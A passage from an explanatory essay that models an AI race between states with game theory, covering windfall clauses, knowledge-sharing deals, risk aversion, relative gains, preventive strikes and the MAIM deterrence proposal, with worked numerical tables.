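Small shares achieve little in this model. A quarter of the prize still leaves the risk above one half.

The winner may still gain from a transfer. In the earlier example, a team with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity has an AI that works with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff without sharing is also 0.2. If it must give away a quarter of the prize, its rival has less reason to overtake, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.3 and its expected payoff becomes 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225. A team so far ahead that it would have been completely safe anyway just loses a quarter of its winnings.

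Real benefits rarely fit one category exactly. A dividend is a transfer. A copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, but the winner may lose customers or a military advantage by sharing it. Some benefits would spill over without any agreement. In the RAND game, B stands for what a country gains by adopting AGI that another has built. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may concentrate on building frontier models and China on spreading and using them. If so, China's B may already be well above zero. Abraham and colleagues note that a second mover might even do better than the first, which would change the game completely.

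### A pledge to give away the winnings

The most detailed study of prize-sharing in the Armstrong model, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), concerns companies. It examines the *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. Under such a clause, AI developers promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The clause was originally meant to promote fairness, and the study examines whether it would also make the race safer.

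Two numbers describe their clause. The *pledged windfall*, τ, is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. *Donation enmity*, d, measures how a firm values those gifts: at 0 they are worth as much to it as winning the money itself, and at 1 they are as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the prize is worth 1 − τd to the winner. The loser benefits from the gifts too, since it also cares about the causes to some extent. The effect on behaviour is the same as if enmity between the firms had fallen from e to

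e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

For example, let e be 0.5, d be 0.4 and the leader's advantage in capability be 0.2. The formulas then give:

| Pledged windfall | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Loser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best with the smallest pledge that guarantees complete safety, here 71%, because a larger pledge only gives away more money. Bova and colleagues find that the smallest such pledge is best whenever the leader would accept any clause at all.

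Each firm would like the others to sign while it stays out, so the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. If one refuses, they all run the ordinary race. Before the firms know their capabilities, they prefer a full pledge to no clause as long as donation enmity is at most one minus the payoff they expect from an ordinary race. With two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, this limit is about 0.4. It rises to 0.67 with five firms, and to 0.93 if enmity between those five is also complete. In the most dangerous races, firms would sign even if they thought the money almost wasted, because the alternative is probably a disaster.

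Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would withdraw once they learned who was ahead. They conclude that this would be rare, because firms that know their capabilities will usually accept a clause at higher levels of donation enmity than firms that do not. But this shows only that the leader would agree to some clause, perhaps a much weaker one. Under the paper's inequality, a leader prefers a full pledge to none only if its safety without the clause would be at most 1 − d. With two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.4, that requires a lead of no more than 0.3. When capabilities are random, as the model assumes, the lead is larger than that 72% of the time. The leader, which is the firm most likely to have to pay, would therefore rather withdraw from the full pledge in most races.

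A promise to share the prize is harder to enforce between states than between companies. A company that breaks its promise can be sued, although O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the proceedings. No court has comparable power over the winner of a race between states. The model assumes that the prize can be divided and that its parts are interchangeable, which is reasonable for profits but not for military superiority. Companies may be willing to sign because they think a windfall is unlikely, whereas a government that is racing presumably expects the prize to be real. Bova and colleagues leave competitors other than firms to future research.

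### Sharing knowledge during the race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a leader that shares part of its knowledge with the laggard before the race ends, on condition that the laggard does no research.

Each state has a stock of discoveries, and the gap between the two stocks is the leader's advantage. Research costs money, succeeds only sometimes, and can cause accidents that harm both states. Every discovery brings some benefit. One of them will be a transformative AI that rewards its owner and harms the other state from then on, but nobody knows which one. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the transformative AI for itself. If either state breaks the deal, it ends permanently and both states race.

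The laggard gives up its chance of winning but receives a steady supply of tested technology for nothing. The leader is certain to win, and only one state is causing accidents. Whether both accept depends on the gap. In one numerical example, the results are:

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to hold back | Willing to share | Deal |
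| 3 or more | Willing to hold back | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to drop out. One that is three behind poses too small a threat for the leader to offer it a share in return for dropping out, but it still races because ordinary discoveries are valuable in themselves. Stafford and Trager call this the *Goldilocks effect*, and it occurs when ordinary discoveries have moderate value. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are worth a great deal, no gap allows a deal and the states always race.

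A deal can be easier to reach when losing the race would do more harm. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1 per period in the same example, the leader refuses to share, whatever the size of the gap, because it has less to fear from a race.

Paying the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge can fail because a laggard that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Eventually it is too weak to race, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and resumes research just before that point, so the leader has no reason to pay in the period before that either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the deal never starts. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard strong enough to punish a leader that breaks its word. The problem arises when ordinary discoveries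 come quickly but transformative AI is far away. In other conditions, paying money works and sharing knowledge does not.

The same feature makes the deal risky for the leader. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology can draw a laggard into the race, and their warning applies here if the laggard researches in secret while still receiving discoveries. In Stafford and Trager's calculations, some deals collapse for this reason, while others survive because the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely to be frequent or severe.

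If the laggard does catch up, the danger to both states may rise or fall. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard deploys the risky technology only if it catches up, so helping it adds to the danger. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it takes risks while it is behind because it has no other way to win, and becomes more careful once it has caught up. Sharing technology is therefore safest with a bitter rival that is already close, although a government would be least willing to share with such a rival.

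Sharing only safety knowledge does not fully solve the problem either. Stafford and colleagues find that when a technology becomes safer, states may deploy more powerful and dangerous versions than they otherwise would. This can cancel the safety benefit, particularly when enmity is low.

### Paying everyone or only those who hold back

In the RAND game, the loser gets a share whether or not it accelerated. A variant could give the share only to a careful loser. With x = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a state that accelerates against a careful rival then expects 0.7(1 − s) − 0.1, which is less than the 0.5 it gets from mutual care once s exceeds 14%. If the rival accelerates, a careful state expects 0.2 + 0.7s, which is more than the 0.4 it gets from mutual acceleration once s exceeds 29%. Care is therefore the dominant strategy when s is above 29%, and the race is no longer an equilibrium.

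| | Restraint becomes possible | Restraint becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Every loser receives the share | 25% | 50% |
| Only a careful loser receives it | 14% | 29% |

These figures assume that a winner that broke the agreement would still give a share to a careful loser, which is a demanding assumption. If a winner that accelerated could keep everything, accelerating against a careful rival would again be worth 0.6, and no share, however large, would change the game. The figures also assume that somebody can tell which states were careful.

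Rivals can also give each other conditional benefits before anyone has won. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add rewards and punishments to their model of teams that imitate successful rivals. A safe team can speed up another safe team, for instance by lending it staff or sharing knowledge, or slow down an unsafe one. Either action also slows the team that takes it. If the prize is large and safe teams are willing to halt their own progress along with an unsafe team's, punishment makes safety prevail wherever safety is better for everyone. But punishment can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited everyone, a problem that rewards avoid.

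Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. The United States also helped some states outside the treaty. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the main suppliers insisted that recipients join non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some states to join. Other research that Stafford and Trager cite suggests that states which received civilian help were more likely both to seek and to acquire nuclear weapons, so a benefit can strengthen its recipient even when it comes with conditions.

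For the joint project in the running example, an unconditional share has a further drawback: it makes refusal more attractive. If the winner of the race gives the loser 25%, and both states trust it to pay, racing is worth 0.30 to the laggard instead of 0.22. The laggard then wants a larger share of the joint project:

| What the loser of a race receives | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together (rounded) |
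|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |
| A transfer of 25% | 41.7% | 63.9% | 105.6% |
| A spillover of 25% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 133.3% |

With linear utility, the transfer moves value from the leader to the laggard without changing the total. The spillover makes the race better for both states, so the joint project is harder to agree on. These figures are based on a fixed 20% risk of catastrophe in the race. If sharing also made the race safer, as it does in the Armstrong model, states would have even less reason to join the project.

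A benefit that the laggard receives only if it joins has the opposite effect. Forethought's plan uses this principle by cutting off AI-related trade with countries that keep training frontier models. In the running example, the two states together value the joint project at 0.04 less than the race. Trade worth 0.04 to the laggard would make up the difference if the laggard kept it only by joining and the leader lost nothing by continuing it. The laggard would then accept 25% of the project, which is what remains after the leader takes its 75%.

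## Choosing how states value resources

So far the running example has used linear utility, which makes a 30% chance of the whole prize worth as much as a certain 30% of it. Few people value large stakes this way. Most would take $30 million over a 30% chance of $100 million. If governments feel the same way about the gains from AI, a share of a joint project is worth more to them than the earlier tables show.

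### Risk aversion

A *utility function* assigns a number to how much a state values a given amount of resources. Its graph is a straight line if utility is linear, and flattens as resources grow if utility is *concave*, because each extra unit is then worth less than the one before. For example, if utility is the square root of resources and the whole prize is worth 1, a state values 9% of the prize at 0.3. It also values a 30% chance of winning everything at 0.3, so it would accept a guaranteed 9% in place of the gamble. Economists call such a state *risk-averse* because it would give up part of its expected gain to avoid a gamble.

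They often use a family of functions with *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is the amount of resources and γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. Utility is linear when γ is 0 and twice the square root of x when γ is 0.5 (the doubling doesn't affect any choices). When γ is 1, utility is instead the natural logarithm of x. A negative γ makes utility *convex*, which means each extra unit is worth more than the last and the state likes to gamble. "Constant relative" means that a state's attitude to a proportional gamble, such as an even chance of doubling or halving its resources, doesn't depend on how much it has.

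Such a function contains more information than a ranking of outcomes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give payoffs in "utils" but warn readers to attach little weight to anything except their order. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but not to determine how large a share must be, because that depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

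### The running example with square-root utility

Winning everything is still worth 1 and ending with nothing is still worth 0, so the value of racing stays at 0.22 for the laggard and 0.54 for the leader. But a share z of the joint project is now worth 0.72√z instead of 0.72z. The required shares become:

- For the laggard: (0.22 / 0.72)² = 9.3%
- For the leader: (0.54 / 0.72)² = 56.3%

These add up to 66% of the project, compared with 106% before. Any share for the laggard between 9% and 44% is now acceptable to both states, whereas no division was before.

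The joint project works as insurance against ending up with nothing. A laggard that races gets nothing 76% of the time, through defeat or catastrophe, and a leader 44%. If the delivery factor stands only for the risk of non-payment, a member of the joint project gets nothing 28% of the time. With linear utility, the project is worth a total of 0.72 to the two states, however they divide it. With square-root utility, a 25% share is worth 0.36 to the laggard and the other 75% is worth 0.62 to the leader. Their total of 0.98 is well above the 0.76 they get from racing.

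The shares required at other levels of risk aversion follow from raising the linear answer to the power 1/(1 − γ):

| γ | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (convex) | 55.3% | 86.6% | 141.9% |
| 0 (linear) | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |
| 0.25 | 20.6% | 68.1% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 9.3% | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.9% | 31.6% | 32.5% |

A deal becomes possible once γ exceeds about 0.09, a very mild degree of risk aversion. Only one side needs to be risk-averse. A laggard with linear utility and a leader with square-root utility together need 87% of the project, and if their utilities are swapped they need 84%. However, risk aversion weakens a state's bargaining position. At a γ of 0.75, the laggard would settle for less than 1% of the project, so it has good reason to appear less risk-averse than it is.

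Risk aversion also supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that close rivals have more reason to cooperate, which linear utility did not. With square-root utility, the surplus depends on the odds:

| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.3% | 56.3% | 65.6% |
| 0.5 | 27.9% | 27.9% | 55.7% |

A leader with a 90% chance of winning ends up with nothing 28% of the time whether it races or joins the project, so joining gives it no insurance. Two evenly matched rivals each have a large risk to insure against. A leader with square-root utility would accept the equal split that Goldstein and Salib propose if its chance of winning is at most 66%, slightly below the 70% in the example.

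Square-root utility also reduces the share that the loser needs. In the game that Abraham and colleagues designed, with x = 0.3 and c = 0.1, linear utility required a loser's share of 25%, which narrows the utility gap between first and second place to 0.5. With square-root utility, the gap is √(1 − s) − √s, where s is the loser's share, and a share of 17% narrows it to 0.5. Giving up 17% of the prize lowers the winner's utility by only 9% but raises the loser's from 0 to 0.41.

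If the loser reliably receives 25%, however, the race itself provides insurance against defeat. If the race's risk of catastrophe stays at 20%, the laggard then needs 42% of the joint project and the leader needs 66%. These shares add up to 108%, so square-root utility no longer makes a deal possible.

### Why a very large prize might make states cautious

The main argument for concave utility is that advanced AI could multiply total resources many times over, while most of what people want is limited. The Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy from the sun as people now use, so even a small fraction of what AI might harvest could make everyone prosperous. In Bostrom's extreme example, a person who owned ten solar systems could satisfy almost any personal need as well as one who owned a thousand galaxies. He calculates that if a single owner of a thousand galaxies gave away 0.1%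 of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems.

Drexler applies this to conflict between states in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) and a later essay of the same title. He imagines two parties that divide a stock of resources and then learn that it will grow. If it grows by half, each still has a strong incentive to seize most of the new total. If it grows a thousandfold, the difference between a 50% and a 90% share is small compared with what either party gains from the growth.

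Suppose a state with logarithmic utility owns half of all resources today. It can accept half of the enlarged total or try to take 90% of it, and if the attempt fails, it keeps only what it owns today. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 41% when resources grow by half, or 92% when they grow a thousandfold.

Growth in resources makes a state more cautious only because a state that tries and fails misses out on that growth. If failure instead leaves it with 10% of the enlarged total, the state needs a 73% chance of success to justify an attempt, however much resources grow. This is because, under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every outcome by the same number never changes a choice.

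The same method shows how the size of the prize affects the running example. Utility is now logarithmic, and each state counts what it already owns as well as what it gains. If states counted only their gains, a γ of 1 or more would make gaining nothing infinitely bad, and a state could not compare two options that both carried some risk of it. Defeat and catastrophe both leave a state with its present resources, and utility is still scaled so that winning everything is worth 1.

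| Prize compared with what each state owns now | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same size | 23.6% | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| 10 times as large | 10.8% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| 1,000 times as large | 0.7% | 17.7% | 18.4% |

With a prize a thousand times larger than present resources, almost any division would suit both sides, including an equal one. Real governments may not reason this way in advance. Bostrom warns that such abundance may not seem realistic enough to comfort a state that fears losing, or to deter it from desperate measures. He thinks shares with a visible market price would reassure it more than the prospect of galaxies.

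Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility gives a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 a year the same value as one from $100 million to $200 million, though most people would be far more eager for the first. He concludes that utility depends on a person's current income when choosing. For someone earning $100,000, utility would then flatten even faster than the logarithm, which strengthens his case.

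### Values that do not flatten

Some aims can absorb any amount of resources. A government that wants to spread its ideology to as many people or planets as possible can gain as much from a second galaxy as from the first. Private wants may also become harder to satisfy. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that returns to wealth may diminish less in the future than they do today if wealth can buy extra years of life, not just entertainment that people lack the time to enjoy.

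A bargain is possible even when values are linear. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can spend it on simulations of themselves or on something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the private use a thousand times as much as the common one. If they all agree to fund the common good, each gives up 1,000 units of value and receives a million. The gain depends heavily on the number of people. Two states that made the same agreement would gain only if each valued the common project more than half as much as its private one, which is a lot to expect of rivals.

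Status and security are harder to share because they depend on rank, which doesn't change when everyone's resources double. Drexler accepts that a desire for power over others remains a problem, but expects growth to make unequal wealth easier to accept, since even the poorer side could live very well. He also expects that states could defend themselves despite large inequalities, so one state's wealth need not threaten another. He leaves a full defence of this claim for later work, although much of his argument depends on it. If a laggard with a tenth of the world's resources can't protect them from the state that owns the rest, it may soon lose them.

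The need to survive can also make gambling attractive. Suppose a state needs 40% of the gains to remain independent, and regards any smaller share as worthless and any larger one as no better. A laggard with a 30% chance of winning would race rather than accept 35%, because accepting means certain defeat. An equal split would still satisfy both states. But if each needed more than half, no division could satisfy both, even if both were deeply afraid of racing.

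### Relative gains

Scholars of international relations debated a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal institutionalists held that states cooperate when all of them benefit. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the realist Joseph Grieco replied that a state may refuse a beneficial deal if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later use the extra strength against it. The Open University's *China and the USA* adds that even many realists expect this worry to matter most when a state faces a powerful and hostile rival, which is how the United States and China tend to see each other.

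A simple utility function for this concern is a state's own gain minus r times its rival's gain. This is the same as giving a weight of 1 − r to the state's own gain and r to its lead over the rival. The state ignores its rival when r = 0 and cares only about its lead when r = 1.

With r = 0.5 and linear utility, a victory is worth 1 to the laggard and a defeat is worth −0.5. Racing is therefore worth 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7) − 0.02 = −0.06. The value of joining depends on who holds the laggard's share if the promise fails. If the rival keeps everything, joining is worth

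0.9 × [0.8 × (z − 0.5(1 − z)) − 0.2 × 0.5] = 1.08z − 0.45,

and the laggard needs 36% instead of 31%. If a failed promise leaves both states with nothing, for instance because the project collapses, the laggard needs only 28%. The next table gives both cases. In the square-root rows, each state subtracts half the square root of its rival's gain.

| Utility, with r = 0.5 | If the promise fails | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together |
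|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nobody gains | 27.8% | 72.2% | 100.0% |
| Linear | The rival keeps everything | 36.1% | 80.6% | 116.7% |
| Square root | Nobody gains | 14.4% | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| Square root | The rival keeps everything | 23.1% | 83.3% | 106.4% |

Concern for relative gains prevents a deal here only when each state also fears that a broken promise would enrich its rival, and that fear is strong enough to cancel the benefit of square-root utility. A joint project between states that watch each other closely would therefore benefit from a rule that destroys or freezes disputed gains, so neither side can keep them.

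Under this function, a defeat is worth −0.5 and a catastrophe 0, so the state would rather both countries were ruined than lose. Enmity, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, then exceeds 1, the highest value their model allows. A modeller who finds that implausible can add a penalty for catastrophe, as in the running example.

Relative gains affect Abraham and colleagues' game more directly. The danger c reduces both countries' payoffs, so a country that dislikes its rival's success minds the danger less. At r = 0.5, the share the loser must receive for restraint to be possible rises from 25% to 42%. At r = 1, the shared danger cancels out, and only an equal split removes the incentive to accelerate.

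Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, concludes that concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less if the original situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. For example, the same game with c = 0.3 is a coordination game, and it becomes a prisoner's dilemma once r exceeds 0.2. With c = 0.6, r must exceed 0.5. Snidal also finds that the effect weakens further with more than two competitors. Two states that cooperate may both pull ahead of the rest, which a state that cares about rank should welcome. But if the United States and China are far ahead of all others in AI, their rivalry is close to the two-state case, where concerns about relative gains obstruct cooperation most.

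Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objects to treating this concern as a fixed preference. In his model, states want only absolute gains, but they care about relative ones when a stronger rival could profitably attack them. If war is too destructive to be worth fighting, the concern fades. On this view, r should be high if AI could disarm an opponent and low if nuclear weapons continue to deter an invasion, as Fearon expects. Adding a large r to a model that already includes the possibility of attack may therefore count the same fear twice.

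Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, is sceptical of the contrast between absolute and relative gains. He argues that a simple game can show that cooperation is beneficial in the long run, but it can't refute a realist who converts its payoffs into relative gains. Babic and Wong (2026) question the payoffs themselves, calling the "AI race" a misnomer because a race normally has a prize that only one side can enjoy. This is a good objection for spillovers such as new medicines, but a weaker one for military superiority.

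### Which function, and whose?

An observer cannot see a state's utility function directly, but can infer something about it from the state's bargaining decisions. In the running example, if the delivery factor is 0.8, a leader that accepts 60% of the joint project must have a γ of at least 0.44. But a leader with linear utility would also accept 60% if it trusted the project completely. To distinguish risk aversion from trust, the observer would need an independent measure of how much the leader believed the promise.

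Decisions about whether to race are just as ambiguous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. A risk-averse government might hold back from racing, but so might one willing to take risks if it doubted AGI was near or expected to copy it cheaply. Laboratory experiments can fix the odds and the prizes, but their subjects are individuals playing for modest sums. Studies of household saving often use a γ of 1 or more, which would make a deal easy to reach in the example, but households, unlike states, do not have to defend themselves against each other.

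The answer also depends on whose utility the model describes. Concave utility is a reasonable assumption for ordinary citizens, since a second fortune would improve their lives much less than the first. Governments can be less cautious than their citizens about a single dam or research programme, because a loss costs each taxpayer very little. This reasoning fails for the AI race because defeat would affect all citizens at once.

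Organisations inside a state may disagree about what share to accept. In a lagging state, a finance ministry focused on living standards might use square-root utility and accept 9% of the joint project. A defence ministry worried about the rival's strength might use an r of 0.5 and insist on 36%. An agency whose budget depended on the national AI programme might reject the project whatever share the state was offered. The government's demand would depend on which of them controlled the negotiations.

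Heads of government also have their own careers and reputations at stake, and may gain more from victory than their publics do. Bostrom's proposal addresses these private motives. If political and business elites in rival countries owned shares in the leading AI company, they would have a personal reason to protect it, even if their defence ministries regarded it as a threat.

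## What a state can expect from striking first

The running example so far assumes that the laggard's best alternative to the joint project is to race, but attacking the leader's programme may be worth more. To isolate the effect of a strike, the example again uses linear utility, gives the loser nothing, and adds no further loss for a catastrophe.

### When striking beats racing

A simple model describes a strike by four quantities: its chance of success, q; the attacker's losses from striking, k, including those from retaliation; what changes if the strike succeeds; and the situation if it fails. The value of k is an average over everything that might follow, so a 2% chance of a war in which the attacker would lose five times the value of the prize adds 0.10 to k.

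Suppose that success sets the leader back just far enough to make the odds even. The laggard then expects 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.38 from the race instead of 0.22, a gain of 0.16. If a failed strike leaves the race as it was, striking is worth

q × 0.38 + (1 − q) × 0.22 − k = 0.22 + 0.16q − k.

Striking is therefore better than racing when the chance of success times the gain from success exceeds the cost. At a cost of 0.10, striking is better only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. At a cost above 0.16, racing is better even if the strike is certain to succeed.

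The answer depends heavily on what success achieves:

| Effect of success | Laggard's chance of winning afterwards | Gain | Success needed at a cost of 0.05 | Success needed at a cost of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short delay | 40% | 0.08 | 62.5% | Never pays |
| Parity | 50% | 0.16 | 31% | 62.5% |
| Permanent denial | 100% | 0.56 | 9% | 18% |

A laggard that strikes first can more realistically hope to delay the leader or draw level with it than to remove it from the race for good, because a state that loses its machines still has its scientists and can rebuild. If permanent removal were possible, a laggard would accept a low chance of success.

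A failed strike may also leave the attacker worse off than before. If the leader retaliates by crippling the laggard's programme, cutting the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 10%, the laggard's expected payoff falls by another 0.16. If launching the strike lowers that payoff by 0.10, the strike then needs an 81% chance of success to break even.

Even a successful strike may gain a state less than it expects. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when all capabilities are public, a leader with a larger lead is more cautious, so a strike that erases the lead makes the rest of the race more dangerous. If a successful strike raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, the laggard would gain 0.11 instead of 0.16.

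### The effect on the bargain

Now suppose a strike has an 80% chance of restoring even odds and reduces the laggard's payoff by 0.05. The laggard then expects 0.22 + 0.128 − 0.05 = 0.298 from striking, so the share of the joint project it requires rises from 31% to 41%. The leader now expects 0.54 − 0.128 = 0.412 if it refuses a deal, so its required share falls from 75% to 57%. Together they require 98.6% of the project, so a deal is only just possible, with the laggard's share between 41.4% and 42.8%.

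A deal is possible because the cost of the strike lowers the combined value of the outside options from 0.76 to 0.71, slightly less than the 0.72 that the project is worth. The shift in the odds does not change the combined value, because the leader loses exactly what the laggard gains. The next table keeps the chance of success at 80% and varies the cost.

| Cost of the strike | Laggard's best alternative | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together (rounded) |
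|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Strike | 45.6% | 57.2% | 102.8% |
| 0.05 | Strike | 41.4% | 57.2% | 98.6% |
| 0.10 | Strike | 34.4% | 57.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.15 | Race | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |

A deal is possible only if the strike costs between 0.04 and 0.128. Below that range, the states save too little by avoiding the attack. Above it, the laggard would not attack, so both states would again compare the project with the race. The range would be wider if the strike also harmed the leader beyond removing its advantage.

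With square-root utility, a deal was already possible without the threat. The threat raises the laggard's minimum acceptable share from 9% to 17% and lowers the leader's from 56% to 33%.

An obvious objection is that such a deal rewards threats. The ability to attack is worth 0.078 to the laggard in the example, so the laggard would spend up to that much to acquire it. The leader gets at most 0.42 from the deal and would get 0.54 from a race that nobody could interrupt, so it would spend up to about 0.12 to make itself safe. All this spending is a waste from the point of view of the two states together. Other states might also notice that the means of attack earn a share. Russia, for instance, cannot otherwise compete in AI, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that it may therefore have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project. (ASI stands for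 artificial superintelligence, and Oscar Delaney is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, or IAPS.)

Whether the leader should refuse to pay depends on why the laggard threatens to strike. At a cost of 0.15, a strike would hurt the laggard too, so the laggard would threaten one only in the hope of being paid, and a leader with a firm reputation for refusing would remove that motive. At a cost of 0.05, the laggard prefers striking to racing even if nobody ever pays it. Refusing then leads to an attack unless the leader also changes one of the four quantities, for example by committing itself to severe retaliation. Delaney lists such a commitment among the policies for people who do not want the United States to give in.

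### When an attack is likeliest

The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider which conditions would tempt leaders to attack. Their framework has four variables, which correspond closely to the quantities above:

- The expected shift in the balance of power, including its size, speed and permanence, determines how much an attacker could gain.
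- The effectiveness of the available methods covers both the chance of success and what success would change.
- The costs of those methods correspond to k.
- The perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival, or of extortionate demands once it is stronger, determines how bad it is to lose.

The incentive to strike also depends on how bad the laggard expects defeat to be. If its government thought it could live with a stronger rival and would still get half the value of the prize after losing, the gain from parity would fall from 0.16 to 0.08. A strike with losses of 0.10 would then never be worthwhile.

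Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. In a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they find the danger greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

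They also think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. No state has a monopoly in the running example, but the example shows why the leader might attack. Removing the laggard from the race would raise the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 100% and its expected payoff by 0.24. If attacking reduces its payoff by 0.10, the leader gains on average when the strike has more than a 42% chance of success, whereas the laggard needs 62.5% for its attempt to restore parity. A state that already had AGI might also have better weapons and defences, so it would lose less by attacking and be more likely to succeed.

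All of this depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that people who advise governments face a dilemma, because teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, yet not telling them seems crazy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But they also quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that took this literally would highly value stopping its rival.

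### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known proposal to use the threat of attack to prevent a race. Under this form of deterrence, called *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

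MAIM rests on claims about each of the four quantities. Sabotage has to be likely enough to work, and Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are vulnerable to methods ranging from covert interference to open physical damage. The attacker's expected losses have to be low enough to make the threat credible, which is more plausible if it can begin with mild measures and escalate only when they fail. A successful attack only has to delay the rival, since the aim is to stop a bid for dominance rather than win the race. Finally, not attacking has to be very bad for the state, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that its survival is in danger whether its rival controls a superintelligence or loses control of it.

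This last claim matters a great deal in the running example. If defeat is worth −1 instead of 0, the gain from parity doubles to 0.32, and a strike that itself lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.10 is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 31%.

Delaney points out that the proposal both predicts that states will behave like this anyway and recommends that they make the arrangement more stable. A commenter on a forum post about the strategy, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, complains that it presents what its authors want as inevitable, like a self-fulfilling prophecy.

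To assess the prediction, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and divides the argument into three steps. He thinks it about 70% likely that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it about 60% likely that China will attack, and if it does, about 60% likely that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he calls the chance that the threat of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. But he counts the second step as true only if attacks cause a delay of that length, so by his estimates the chance of the delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down.

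### The case against sabotage

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Delaney collects other objections from researchers at IAPS and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and replies to them.

Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. In the running example, suppose the laggard is only 60% sure that the leader is pulling ahead, and would gain nothing by striking if the leader is not. The expected gain from a successful strike falls to 0.096, so a strike that costs 0.10 is not worth making even if it is certain to work. Delaney replies that American laboratories are probably not secure enough to keep Chinese spies out, and that the decisive period is likely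 to last months or years, which would give China time to notice. But he concedes that it is easier for spies to report what a laboratory is doing than for anyone to predict the consequences.

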